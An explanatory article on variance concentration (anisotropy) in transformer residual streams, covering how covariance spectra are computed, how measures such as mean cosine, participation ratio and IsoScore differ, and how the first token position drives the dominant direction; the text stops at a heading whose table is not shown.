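# Anisotropy and spectral concentration in transformer residual streams

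## What the residual stream and its spectrum are

A transformer language model predicts the next piece of a text. For each piece it has received, it holds a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and its layers revise that vector one after another. Interpretability researchers call this vector the residual stream. Over many texts, residual-stream vectors vary a great deal along a few directions and hardly at all along most others.

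In the middle layers the unevenness can be extreme. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that one direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in ten models whose vectors have from 512 to 8,192 dimensions. A direction's share of the variance does not by itself show what information it carries. It would take a separate argument to show that most of what a model has worked out about its text lies along that one direction, or that grammar occupies the high-variance directions and meaning the low-variance ones.

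### A running sum

Before anything else happens, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A lookup table, the embedding, supplies a starting vector for each token. The vector has $d$ coordinates: 768 in GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It then passes through a stack of blocks with two layers each. The attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token by itself. Neither overwrites the vector. Each computes a new vector and adds it to the old one:

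$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the token's vector before layer $l$, and $F_l$ is what that layer computes from it (and, for attention, from earlier tokens' vectors). The residual stream at any depth is therefore the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it this way and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and what one layer adds remains available to later layers until one of them cancels it. Room in the channel is limited. An MLP typically has four times as many internal units as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 the units that have contributed to the sum outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one.

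If someone adds a vector $v$ to the residual stream at layer 10, the stream at layer 20 is not simply shifted by $v$, because the layers in between receive altered input and compute different outputs. The size of a component at one layer is therefore not a measure of its effect at a later one. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that the activations of a network without any residual connections can also be written as a weighted sum of layer outputs, with weights of zero and one, so being able to write the stream as a sum does not guarantee anything about how a change will propagate.

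Normalisation is a large part of the reason. The common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, so (3, 4) and (3000, 4000) give the same output. The original transformer normalised the sum of each block's input and output, $\text{Norm}(x + F(x))$. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) showed that this design produces large gradients near the output at the start of training, and that normalising the block's input instead avoids them. This second form, $x + F(\text{Norm}(x))$, is called Pre-LN and is now the usual one. In *Peri-LN* (2025), Kim, Lee and colleagues gave that name to a variant that also normalises the block's output, $x + \text{Norm}(F(\text{Norm}(x)))$. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use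 this variant.

In both newer designs, the running sum stays unnormalised between blocks, so a few vectors can grow extremely long while every layer still receives input of ordinary length. The spectrum therefore depends on where one measures it. Delisle and Tan took their vectors after a block's two layers and before the next normalisation, where the differences in length are still present.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of $d$ numbers for each item in the vocabulary. The dot product of a row with the normalised vector is that item's score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The stream has a simple algebraic relation to the model's predictions only at this point.

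Some models from 2026 have several residual streams instead of one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that carry several parallel vectors per token and mix them between blocks with learned matrices, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) keeps this design. Each layer still receives a single $d$-dimensional vector, which is a mixture of the streams. Peng, Rai and colleagues point out in *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. Anyone applying such methods to these models has to choose whether to measure one stream, all of them together, or the mixture that a layer receives.

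### From a table of vectors to a spectrum

To obtain a spectrum, a researcher runs text through a model, stops at one layer and stacks the vectors as rows of a table. With $M$ passages of $L$ tokens the table has $M \times L$ rows and $d$ columns, as in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026). Delisle and Tan used five million tokens from Wikipedia articles. The next step is to subtract the average vector $\mu$ from every row and form the covariance matrix:

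$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top$$

Each diagonal entry of $C$ is the variance of one coordinate, and an off-diagonal entry is positive when its two coordinates tend to rise and fall together.

Two dimensions are enough to see what happens next. Take four vectors: (7, 7), (1, 1), (5, 3) and (3, 5). Their average is (4, 4), and subtracting it leaves (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The average squared first coordinate is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5, the second coordinate gives 5 too, and the average product of the two is (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4. So

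$$C = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 4\\ 4 & 5\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), which points in the same direction and is nine times as long. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1). Directions that a matrix only stretches are its eigenvectors, and the stretch factors are its eigenvalues, here 9 and 1. For a covariance matrix, each eigenvalue is also the variance of the data along its eigenvector, so the cloud is long along the diagonal and thin across it. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, and its fraction of the total variance, called the PC1 share, is 9/(9 + 1) = 90%.

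The calculation for GPT-2 is the same, but with 768 eigenvalues instead of two. Sorted from largest to smallest, they form the activation spectrum, which later formulas reduce to a single number in different ways.

Eigenvalues do not depend on the choice of coordinates, so rotating the whole cloud leaves them unchanged. This makes them suitable for describing the residual stream, because Elhage and colleagues observed that rotating it, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behaviour. In theory, then, no single coordinate should be special, but in practice some are. Researchers at Anthropic tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the updates to each coordinate separately. They ruled out layer normalisation and rounding error as causes. An outlier dimension is a single coordinate with unusually large values or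 variance, so it is a different kind of object from a principal component, even when the two nearly coincide.

Many studies use a second spectrum, which is computed from the rows of the unembedding matrix and needs no text. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) average the products $\gamma(w)\gamma(w)^\top$ over vocabulary items $w$, where $\gamma(w)$ is the row for $w$, and add a small constant to the diagonal. They call the result a covariance but note that it is strictly a second-moment matrix, because they do not subtract the mean.

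Leaving the mean in can matter a good deal. For the four vectors above, the second-moment matrix has eigenvalues 41 and 1, so the top share rises from 90% to almost 98% for the same points. Acharya and colleagues' main result held when they removed the mean. Confusing the two spectra is a larger risk. A direction can be at the high-variance end of the unembedding spectrum and the low-variance end of the activation spectrum, because the first is computed from the model's vocabulary weights and the second from its activations on text.

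### Two meanings of anisotropy

Researchers call this unevenness anisotropy, and they use the word for two different things. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) mentions both in its introduction. The first is that vectors crowd into a narrow cone, so even unrelated ones have high cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them). The second is that they concentrate along a few dominant directions.

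The cone comes from a common offset. For example, the vectors (11, 10), (9, 10), (10, 11) and (10, 9) all point in almost the same direction, and every pair has a cosine above 0.99. Subtracting their mean, (10, 10), leaves (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The covariance of these vectors has two equal eigenvalues of 0.5, so they are not stretched in any direction.

The points (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) average to zero, and any two are either perpendicular or opposite, so there is no cone. But the eigenvalues are 50 and 0.5, so one direction holds 99% of the variance. Real activations can both form a cone and have concentrated variance, as the cloud in the previous worked example does.

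A measure that doesn't subtract the mean can't be used to distinguish the offset cloud from the stretched cloud. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) defines anisotropy as the share of the total squared length that lies along the top direction, without centring. Under that definition, anisotropy is 99.8% for the offset cloud and 99% for the stretched cloud. A high value is therefore possible even when the variance is equal in every direction.

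### Syntax, meaning and the tools for finding them

Tests of syntactic information cover part of speech, agreement, or parse structure (which word in a sentence depends on which). Acharya and colleagues use part-of-speech tagging. Delisle and Tan test agreement by editing a model's activations to try to switch its preference between *is* and *are*. Semantic tests cover the meanings of words (synonyms, antonyms, an animal and its young) or paraphrase (whether two sentences mean the same thing). Some word lists include items that are closer to general knowledge than to word meaning, such as Acharya and colleagues' pairs of countries and their languages.

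Morphology, the way words change form, can involve both grammar and meaning. *Walked* differs from *walk* in grammatical form and in the time it refers to. Acharya and colleagues group ten verb morphology contrasts separately from six grammatical contrasts, seven semantic contrasts and four language pairs. Two studies of the same activations can reach different answers if one classes tense as syntax and the other classes it as meaning. Word frequency is also hard to separate from syntax, because the most common words in English, such as *the* and *of*, are also the most grammatical. Bernas and colleagues raise the concern that the geometry people see in these models may largely reflect syntax and frequency rather than meaning.

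Most of the evidence comes from three tools. One is the probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a property such as part of speech from activations. If the probe does well on text it was not trained on, the activations contain the property in a readable form, though the model itself may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of directions. Researchers hope that each entry matches one recognisable feature. The sparse autoencoders Delisle and Tan trained on GPT-2 have 3,072 entries and use at most 64 per token.

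A concept direction is a vector that researchers take to represent one contrast, such as singular versus plural. The simplest way to find one is to average the difference in activation over many word pairs. Acharya and colleagues also take directions from probe weights and sparse autoencoder entries.

### Why variance is not yet information

Variance measures how far values spread. A direction with zero variance has the same value for every token, so it cannot carry information that distinguishes one token from another. Above zero, the amount of variance is only loosely related to the amount of information. If every layer that adds to a direction added ten times as much, and every layer that takes input from it gave it a tenth of the weight, the network would compute the same thing, ignoring normalisation, but the variance along that direction would be a hundred times larger.

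A single token can also produce nearly all of the variance. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens, the first with a vector of length 1,000 and the other 99 with vectors of length 10 scattered evenly around the origin. The first principal component then points along the first token's vector and holds about 99% of the variance. If that vector is the same in every passage, a token's position along the component shows little more than whether it is the first token. This is close to what happens in real models. Delisle and Tan trace the dominant direction to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe these values as biases that do not depend on the input.

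*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) tested GPT-2 with only the highest-variance directions kept in blocks 3 to 8. After block 3, 2 of the model's 768 directions hold 90% of the variance. The test measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The intact model scored 47. Perplexity rose to 3,441 with 8 directions, which hold about 95% of the variance, and was still 145 with 256 directions, which hold about 99.9%. The model therefore needs some of the information in the last 0.1% of the variance, but the experiment does not show that it can do without the top directions.

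Salfati summarizes this with a formula in which a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to changes along it. The formula is a useful reminder that importance doesn't depend on variance alone, but it is hard to reconcile with Salfati's own measurements. Average sensitivity was roughly the same in all 768 directions, so the formula implies that importance is concentrated in the same few directions as variance, while the perplexities imply that it is spread broadly. Measuring sensitivity with small changes to one direction at a time probably misses the effect of removing hundreds together.

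A direction's importance can also be measured by its effect on the output. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) points out that a large change in the stream can barely alter the model's predictions if it lies in directions that the unembedding matrix maps close to zero. The paper also reports that the direction tied to prediction is nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variance, at 84° and 86° on two sets of prompts. On their own, these angles are weak evidence that prediction and variance are separate, because most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to any given axis. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is typically within about one degree of perpendicular. Interpreting the angles therefore requires a random-direction baseline, which is the score that randomly chosen directions get on the same spectrum.

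## How the spectrum is measured

Computing a random-direction baseline requires a spectrum, and the spectrum depends on choices researchers make before they compute any eigenvalues. As a result, two papers can correctly report effective ranks that differ by a factor of a hundred for the same layer of the same model.

### From text to eigenvalues

Delisle and Tan document their procedure closely enough to follow it step by step:

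1. Choose the text. They used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, ran each entry through the model separately and cut it off after 128 tokens.
2. Choose a layer and a point within it. They took the middle block, after its two layers had added their output.
3. Choose token positions. They kept every token, including the special ones that some tokenizers insert at the start of a text, and dropped only padding (filler that makes the passages in a batch equally long).
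4. Collect the vectors and subtract their mean. Their mean came from all five million vectors.
5. Form the covariance matrix and compute its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. They used the first 50,000 vectors and 64-bit arithmetic, although the models themselves ran in 16-bit.
6. Summarise the eigenvalues. Their summary was the PC1 share.

Other studies differ from this at nearly every step. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, keep only the last token's vector from each text, mostly at the last layer, because it determines the model's next prediction. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, also keep only the last token's vector, but at every layer, for 15,000 samples of web text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues build a separate table for each prompt, leave it uncentred, and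 average the results over prompts. *DepthKV* (2026), a paper on shrinking the memory a model keeps of earlier tokens, also computes its measures separately for each text, but centres each table first.

### Mean pairwise cosine

The most common measure of the narrow cone needs no eigenvalues at all. It is the average cosine similarity over pairs of vectors:

$$\overline{\cos} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{x_i^\top x_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}$$

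In practice, researchers estimate the mean cosine from a sample of pairs. If $m$ is the average of the vectors after each is scaled to length one, the mean cosine over all pairs is almost exactly $\|m\|^2$ for large $N$. It therefore measures how strongly the vectors share a common direction, but not whether the rest of their variation is spread evenly across directions or concentrated in a few.

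In *IsoScore*, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) tested the mean cosine on artificial data. They drew points from a ten-dimensional Gaussian with equal variance in every direction and moved its mean away from the origin. The covariance stayed the same, but the mean cosine rose towards 1, which would have counted as extreme anisotropy in many earlier papers. They conclude that the mean cosine doesn't measure isotropy, which they define purely by the covariance. They are right that it doesn't measure unequal variance, but it is still the natural way to check whether vectors share an offset.

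Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, go further and write that the average cosine is zero for any data with zero mean, whatever its shape. This fails for lopsided data, and residual streams are often lopsided. In the earlier passage of 100 tokens, the first vector has length 1,000 and the other 99 have length 10 and are scattered around the origin in many dimensions. Before centring, the average cosine is about zero. The mean has length 10 and lies along the first vector, so subtracting it shifts the other 99 vectors 10 units in the opposite direction, which creates a cone and raises the average cosine to 0.48. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the mean cosine both before and after centring, which seems the safest practice.

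### From eigenvalues to one number

The other measures start from the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$ of the covariance matrix. Write $p_i = \lambda_i/\sum_j \lambda_j$ for the fraction of the variance along the $i$th principal component, so that the PC1 share is $p_1$. The participation ratio is

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

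The participation ratio equals $D$ if $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. One extra, tiny eigenvalue raises the rank of a matrix by 1 but hardly changes the participation ratio.

The entropy of the spectrum is $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. It is zero when one direction holds all the variance and largest when every direction holds the same amount. Its exponential, $\exp(H)$, which many papers call the effective rank, equals $D$ when all $D$ eigenvalues are equal.

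Suppose a layer has only four directions, with eigenvalues 90, 5, 3 and 2. The participation ratio is $100^2/(8100+25+9+4) = 1.23$, and the exponentiated entropy is 1.53. Some authors compute the entropy from singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues (here 9.49, 2.24, 1.73 and 1.41). The exponentiated entropy is then 2.85. The values in the right-hand column are computed without the top direction.

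| Measure | 90, 5, 3, 2 | 5, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 share | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Participation ratio | 1.23 | 2.63 |
| Exponentiated entropy, eigenvalues | 1.53 | 2.80 |
| Exponentiated entropy, singular values | 2.85 | 2.95 |
| IsoScore (defined below) | 0.08 | 0.82 |

By most of these measures, the layer is close to one-dimensional. With the top direction removed, it uses the remaining three fairly evenly. Both descriptions are accurate, but readers can't see the second if a paper reports only the left-hand column.

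The PC1 share does not show how the remaining variance is distributed, so eigenvalues of 90, 10, 0 and 0 would also give 0.90. The participation ratio is little better once one direction dominates. Because $\sum p_i^2$ is at least $p_1^2$, the ratio cannot exceed $1/p_1^2$, which is 1.235 for a PC1 share of 0.90. It stays at 1.23 whether the other 10% of the variance is spread over three directions or three thousand, while the exponentiated entropy rises from 1.5 to 3.1. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025), which studies the internal units of MLPs, reports both measures because dominant eigenvalues drive the participation ratio, while the entropy also responds to the long tail.

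Differences like the one between 1.53 and 2.85 have caused some confusion over a measure called RankMe. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *RankMe* for judging image models without labelled data. They took the entropy of the singular values of the uncentred table. Li and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both use the name for a number computed from the centred covariance matrix, and Li and colleagues' printed formula uses that matrix's eigenvalues. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) distinguishes the two measures because taking square roots shrinks the lead of a dominant direction, so the original RankMe can still fall in a healthy model whose covariance effective rank is already close to its minimum of 1. Garrido and colleagues advise using RankMe only to compare runs of the same training method, because other things besides rank affect performance.

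"Effective rank" has at least one more meaning. *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (2026) uses it for the number of singular values of a model's memory matrix that are larger than one ten-thousandth of the largest. The example spectrum would have an effective rank of 4 by this definition.

Another approach describes the shape of the whole curve. Li and colleagues observe that the eigenvalues of language models roughly follow a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, and report the exponent $\alpha$ as a metric called α-ReQ. A larger exponent means a steeper drop. Unlike effective rank, it does not grow with the number of dimensions, which helps when comparing models of different widths. However, a single slope describes a spectrum poorly when one eigenvalue is far larger than the rest and the rest decline smoothly. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all four example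 eigenvalues gives $\alpha = 2.76$, while starting the fit at the second gives 1.32. Garrido and colleagues object that the method's assumptions do not hold for representations that have collapsed onto a few directions, which is the case of most interest here.

### IsoScore and IsoScore*

Rudman and colleagues wanted a score that depends on the covariance alone and runs from 0, for a line, to 1, for a perfectly round cloud. IsoScore takes the vector of $n$ eigenvalues, scales it to length $\sqrt{n}$, and measures its distance from a vector of ones, which is what a round cloud would give:

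$$\hat\lambda = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\lambda}{\|\lambda\|}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\|\hat\lambda - \mathbf{1}\|}{\sqrt{2(n-\sqrt{n})}}, \qquad \iota = \frac{\left(n - \delta^2(n-\sqrt{n})\right)^2 - n}{n(n-1)}$$

This looks new but isn't. Expanding the squared distance gives $\|\hat\lambda - \mathbf{1}\|^2 = 2n - 2\sqrt{n\,PR}$. The large bracket in the last formula then becomes $\sqrt{n\,PR}$, and everything reduces to

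$$\iota = \frac{PR - 1}{n - 1}$$

IsoScore is the participation ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and it is equally insensitive to the tail of the spectrum. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* uses the same rescaling and calls it hard spectral rank.

The critique that came with IsoScore has probably mattered more than the formula. Rudman and colleagues put their score and four older measures through six tests, such as whether a measure changes when the cloud moves or rotates, and whether it rises in proportion to the number of dimensions in use. None of the older measures passed all six. An estimate of intrinsic dimension (the dimension of the surface on which the points lie) gave 2.0 both for a two-dimensional cloud with variances of 1 and 1 and for one with variances of 75 and 1. The share of variance in the top $k$ components depends on the researcher's choice of $k$. The partition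 score sums $\exp(c^\top x)$ over all points for different unit vectors $c$ and divides the smallest sum by the largest. It changed with the mean, and rotating one cloud changed it from 0.445 to 0.673. Rudman and colleagues did not test the participation ratio, which would have passed all six tests after the same rescaling.

In an earlier study of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, the mean cosine had suggested that later layers are less isotropic than early ones. When the study was repeated with IsoScore, scores were below 0.18 throughout, with no significant decline between earlier and later layers. The earlier trend therefore concerned the vectors' offset from the origin, but was reported as a finding about variance. Sampling may have added to the problem, because some of the older studies averaged over as few as 1,000 pairs drawn from millions of tokens.

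IsoScore* is Rudman and Eickhoff's version for use during training, where a program must compute the score on small batches and differentiate it. Before taking eigenvalues, it mixes the covariance of the batch, $\Sigma_X$, with a covariance $\Sigma_S$ from a much larger sample:

$$\Sigma_\zeta = (1-\zeta)\,\Sigma_X + \zeta\,\Sigma_S$$

With $\zeta = 0$, IsoScore* is the same as ordinary IsoScore. Like every measure in the table, it measures how uneven a spectrum is but doesn't identify which directions make it uneven. Two models with the same spectrum would get the same score even if one encoded part of speech along the direction with eigenvalue 90 and word meaning along the direction with eigenvalue 2, and the other did the reverse. Finding where syntax or meaning is encoded requires examining the eigenvectors.

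### Choices that change the answer

Centring removes an offset that all tokens share, but it has little effect on a few enormous vectors. Suppose a fraction $f$ of tokens have the value $M$ along some direction and the rest have values near zero. The average squared value along that direction is $fM^2$ and the variance is $f(1-f)M^2$, so if one token in a hundred is enormous, centring removes only 1% of the average squared value. The mean and the first principal component then point in almost the same direction. Delisle and Tan measured a cosine of 0.949 between them, ignoring sign, in the middle of Pythia-1.4B, an open research model. Subtracting the average over the whole corpus preserves differences between texts, whereas subtracting each text's own average, as *DepthKV* does, removes whatever its tokens have in common, presumably including much of its topic.

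Including the first token can determine the result, and its effect depends on passage length. In the example with one very long first vector, the same model's PC1 share falls from 99% for passages of 100 tokens to 91% for 1,000 tokens and 50% for 10,000. Studies that keep only the last token leave out the first, so their spectra are not comparable with Delisle and Tan's default. Delisle and Tan tried three ways of leaving out the first token: dropping the first position, dropping all special tokens, and configuring the tokenizer not to add a start token. In some models these gave very different PC1 shares.

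Researchers can also read a block at several points. *DepthKV* uses four, two of which are outside the residual stream, at the output of the attention layer or the MLP before the model adds it to the stream. Normalisation also makes a large difference, even within the stream. Dividing each vector by its own root mean square gives all tokens the same length, so that no single token can dominate. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* found that this moved the effective rank of one intermediate layer from 1.06 to 309. The model's own normalisation usually applies learned weights as well. The same paper avoids dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, because that erases the differences between coordinates that the measurement is meant to detect. Multiplying the whole table by one constant changes nothing, as *How Language Models Compress and Compare*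 (2026) notes. Raw vectors are the right choice for describing what the running sum contains, and normalised ones for describing what the next layer receives.

Averaging token vectors over a sentence can change the order of directions in the spectrum. Suppose one direction has a variance of 9 and takes an independent value at every token, while another has a variance of 1 and keeps the same value throughout a sentence. Across single tokens, the first accounts for 90% of their combined variance. Averaging over sentences of 25 tokens reduces the first direction's variance to 9/25 = 0.36 but leaves the second's at 1. Part of speech changes from word to word and topic mostly doesn't, so averaging should favour topic. A study of sentence averages could therefore place meaning nearer the high-variance end than a study of single tokens from the same model.

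The last problem is having too few samples for the number of dimensions. After centring, $N$ vectors can produce at most $N-1$ nonzero eigenvalues. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore cannot have an effective rank above 99, even in a model with 4,096 dimensions, and measures that researchers compute prompt by prompt tend to rise with prompt length. More samples than dimensions do not remove the bias straight away. Chun and colleagues derived an approximate rule for a table with $P$ inputs and $Q$ coordinates drawn from a larger population:

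$$\frac{1}{PR_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{PR_{\text{true}}}$$

The $1/Q$ term disappears when researchers record every coordinate of a residual stream, but the bias from having few samples remains. Rudman and Eickhoff's test case shows how large it can be. They used a 768-dimensional Gaussian with variances of 10, 6, 4 and 4 in four directions and 1 in the rest. Its true participation ratio is 666, and they give its IsoScore as 0.86. According to the rule, 700 samples would yield a participation ratio of about 341 and an IsoScore of 0.44, making a nearly isotropic distribution look strongly anisotropic. Rudman and Eickhoff found that IsoScore underestimates in this way, and that mixing in a covariance from 75,000 other points largely corrects it. Chun and colleagues trace the bias to terms in the sums that pair an input with itself, and correct for it without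 a second sample by leaving those terms out.

Their rule assumes vectors of similar length, so it does not apply to a stream with massive activations. A small sample from such a stream may contain too many of the rare, very long vectors, or none.

Small samples most distort the low-variance end of the spectrum, where semantic information supposedly sits. If the true variance were equal in all 8,192 dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B, 50,000 independent samples would still produce eigenvalues from about 0.35 to 1.97 times the true value, by a standard result on random matrices (the Marchenko–Pastur law). Tokens from one passage are not independent, which increases the error. Delisle and Tan needed only the top direction, for which 50,000 vectors are plenty. A claim about the thousandth direction needs far more data, and a claim about a block of neighbouring directions is safer, because eigenvectors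 with nearly equal eigenvalues can rotate into one another from one sample to the next.

### Ordering directions by the unembedding spectrum

Some studies do not order directions by the variance of activations at all. Acharya and colleagues order them by the unembedding spectrum. Let $G$ be the table whose $n$ rows are the unembedding vectors $\gamma(w)$ of the vocabulary items they include. The spectrum then consists of the eigenvalues of

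$$S = \frac{G^\top G}{n} + \tau I$$

which they leave uncentred by default. The constant $\tau$ keeps the matrix safely invertible. It adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, so it doesn't change the order, but it does make the spectrum look flatter. Adding 10 to each eigenvalue in the earlier example would raise the participation ratio from 1.23 to 1.86.

Apart from $\tau$, the eigenvalue for a unit direction $u$ is the average of $(\gamma(w)^\top u)^2$ over the vocabulary. This is the mean squared change in the scores when the normalised final vector moves one unit along $u$. A high-variance direction in the unembedding spectrum is therefore one the output is sensitive to, while in the activation spectrum it is one along which the model's vectors vary as it processes text. The typical effect on the scores depends on both quantities. For example, an activation variance of 100 with an unembedding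 eigenvalue of 0.01 produces the same average squared change in scores as a value of 1 for each.

Centring also has a different meaning here. Raising every item's score by the same amount doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Such a change appears as a large effect in the uncentred matrix but is removed from the centred one, so the centred version is closer to what affects predictions. Acharya and colleagues also varied the set of vocabulary items and the weight given to each. By default every item counts once, so a rare word fragment has as much influence on the spectrum as *the*, whereas in the activation spectrum common words weigh more because they occur more often. Their central result on concept directions held for all eight versions of the matrix they tried, so it is robust to how the unembedding spectrum is built, but it does not carry over to the activation spectrum.

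## What measurements across models, layers and training show

Researchers measured the cosine similarity between hidden states years before they measured how variance is spread across principal components, because cosine similarity was already the usual way to compare word vectors. The two sets of results can look contradictory, since GPT-2 is most anisotropic in its last layer by cosine similarity, while similar models are most anisotropic in their middle layers by the first principal component's share of the variance.

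### Early surveys by cosine

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared GPT-2 with BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, and ELMo, an older recurrent model without self-attention. Ethayarajh ran sentences from a series of similarity benchmarks through each model, drew 1,000 word occurrences at random for each layer and averaged the cosine similarity over pairs. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose to almost 1 in layer 12. The averages in BERT and ELMo also tended to rise with depth, although BERT's second-to-last layer had a much higher average than its last. The only layer without a cone was ELMo's input layer, which builds a word's vector from its letters and ignores the context. Ethayarajh concluded that the cone is inherent to putting words in context, or at least a by-product of it.

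Raw cosine similarities are hard to interpret when vectors lie in a narrow cone. If two uses of *dog* have a cosine of 0.95 but random pairs of words average 0.99, the two uses are less alike than a typical random pair. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-pair average from every similarity. After this correction, words such as *the*, *of* and *to* had some of the most context-dependent vectors, although they have few senses. This matters for later claims about syntax, because a grammatical word does not have one fixed place in the residual stream.

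Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, objected that the unevenness comes from measuring all the vectors together. They identified isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces in the space, and argued that it is isotropic once these are taken into account. To see how clusters could have this effect, suppose 99% of the vectors form a round cloud in 100 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each, and the other 1% form a round cloud with the same variance, centred 100 units away. The gap between the clouds adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99 to the variance along one direction, so the PC1 share of the whole set is 100/199, or about 50%, compared with 1% within either cloud.

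Rajaee and Pilehvar tried the same idea with a different measure in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021). They clustered the vectors with k-means and subtracted each cluster's mean. BERT and RoBERTa became almost isotropic, but GPT-2 was still far from it, which contradicts Cai and colleagues' finding. Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest that the earlier reliance on cosine similarity may explain the difference, which is plausible because the mean cosine is a poor test for unequal variance.

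### Which tokens produce the dominant direction

Measurements from 2026 show that in some models a tiny cluster accounts for almost all of the variance. Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component accounted for 99.9% of the variance in the middle block of Qwen-2.5-7B, 97% in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, 96% in Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, and 93% in Pythia-160M. Google's Gemma models had the lowest shares, 78% for Gemma-2-2B and 70% for Gemma-2-9B.

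The table shows PC1 shares from a smaller sample of texts, each up to 128 tokens long, with and without the first position. For Llama and Gemma, it also includes runs without the start token.

| Model | All tokens | First position left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token | 98.2% | 91.3% |
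| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start token | 8.8% | 8.7% |

In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, nearly everything extreme about the spectrum comes from the first position in each text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, that position supplied roughly 60% of the dominant variance. Excluding it reduced the ratio of the first component's variance to that of all other components combined from about 770 to about 310. The first component's share of total variance hides this drop because other positions supplied enough variance to keep the share near 100%.

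The effect of removing the start token differs between models. In Llama, removing it raises the already high PC1 share, and excluding the first position no longer lowers that share, so extreme vectors must also appear at later positions. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the start token makes the dominant direction disappear.

The 66.7% figure for Gemma is probably misleading. When Delisle and Tan excluded all special tokens, not just the first position, the share fell to 14.9%. With a limit of 512 tokens per text, excluding the first position left the share unchanged to two decimal places. This would be expected if the first position usually held padding and the start token came later. If so, Gemma belongs with GPT-2 and Llama.

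Vector length identifies the responsible tokens more directly. In Qwen3-8B-Base, a later Qwen model, Delisle and Tan removed every vector more than five times as long as the median, which was 0.8% of the tokens, or about one per 128-token passage. The PC1 share fell from 99.7% to 2.9% at layer 7, and from 99.1% to 2.5% at layer 18. The cluster description from Cai and colleagues fits this model fairly well, except that one of the clusters contains less than 1% of the tokens.

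Delisle and Tan's figures for Pythia-160M also confirm that longer passages dilute the extreme vectors. The PC1 share was 88% for chunks of 128 tokens, 67% for 512 and 33% for 2,049. The ratio of PC1's share to the combined share of all other components was 7.1, 2.0 and 0.49, falling by a factor of about four each time the length quadrupled. Raising the limit from 128 to 512 tokens in the earlier sample had hardly any effect on Pythia-160M, but most Wikipedia entries in that sample were short, so the higher limit added only a third more tokens.

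### How the spectrum changes with depth

Delisle and Tan also measured Pythia-160M at every layer, along with three copies that had random weights and no training. They number the layers from 0, and this is a selection from their results:

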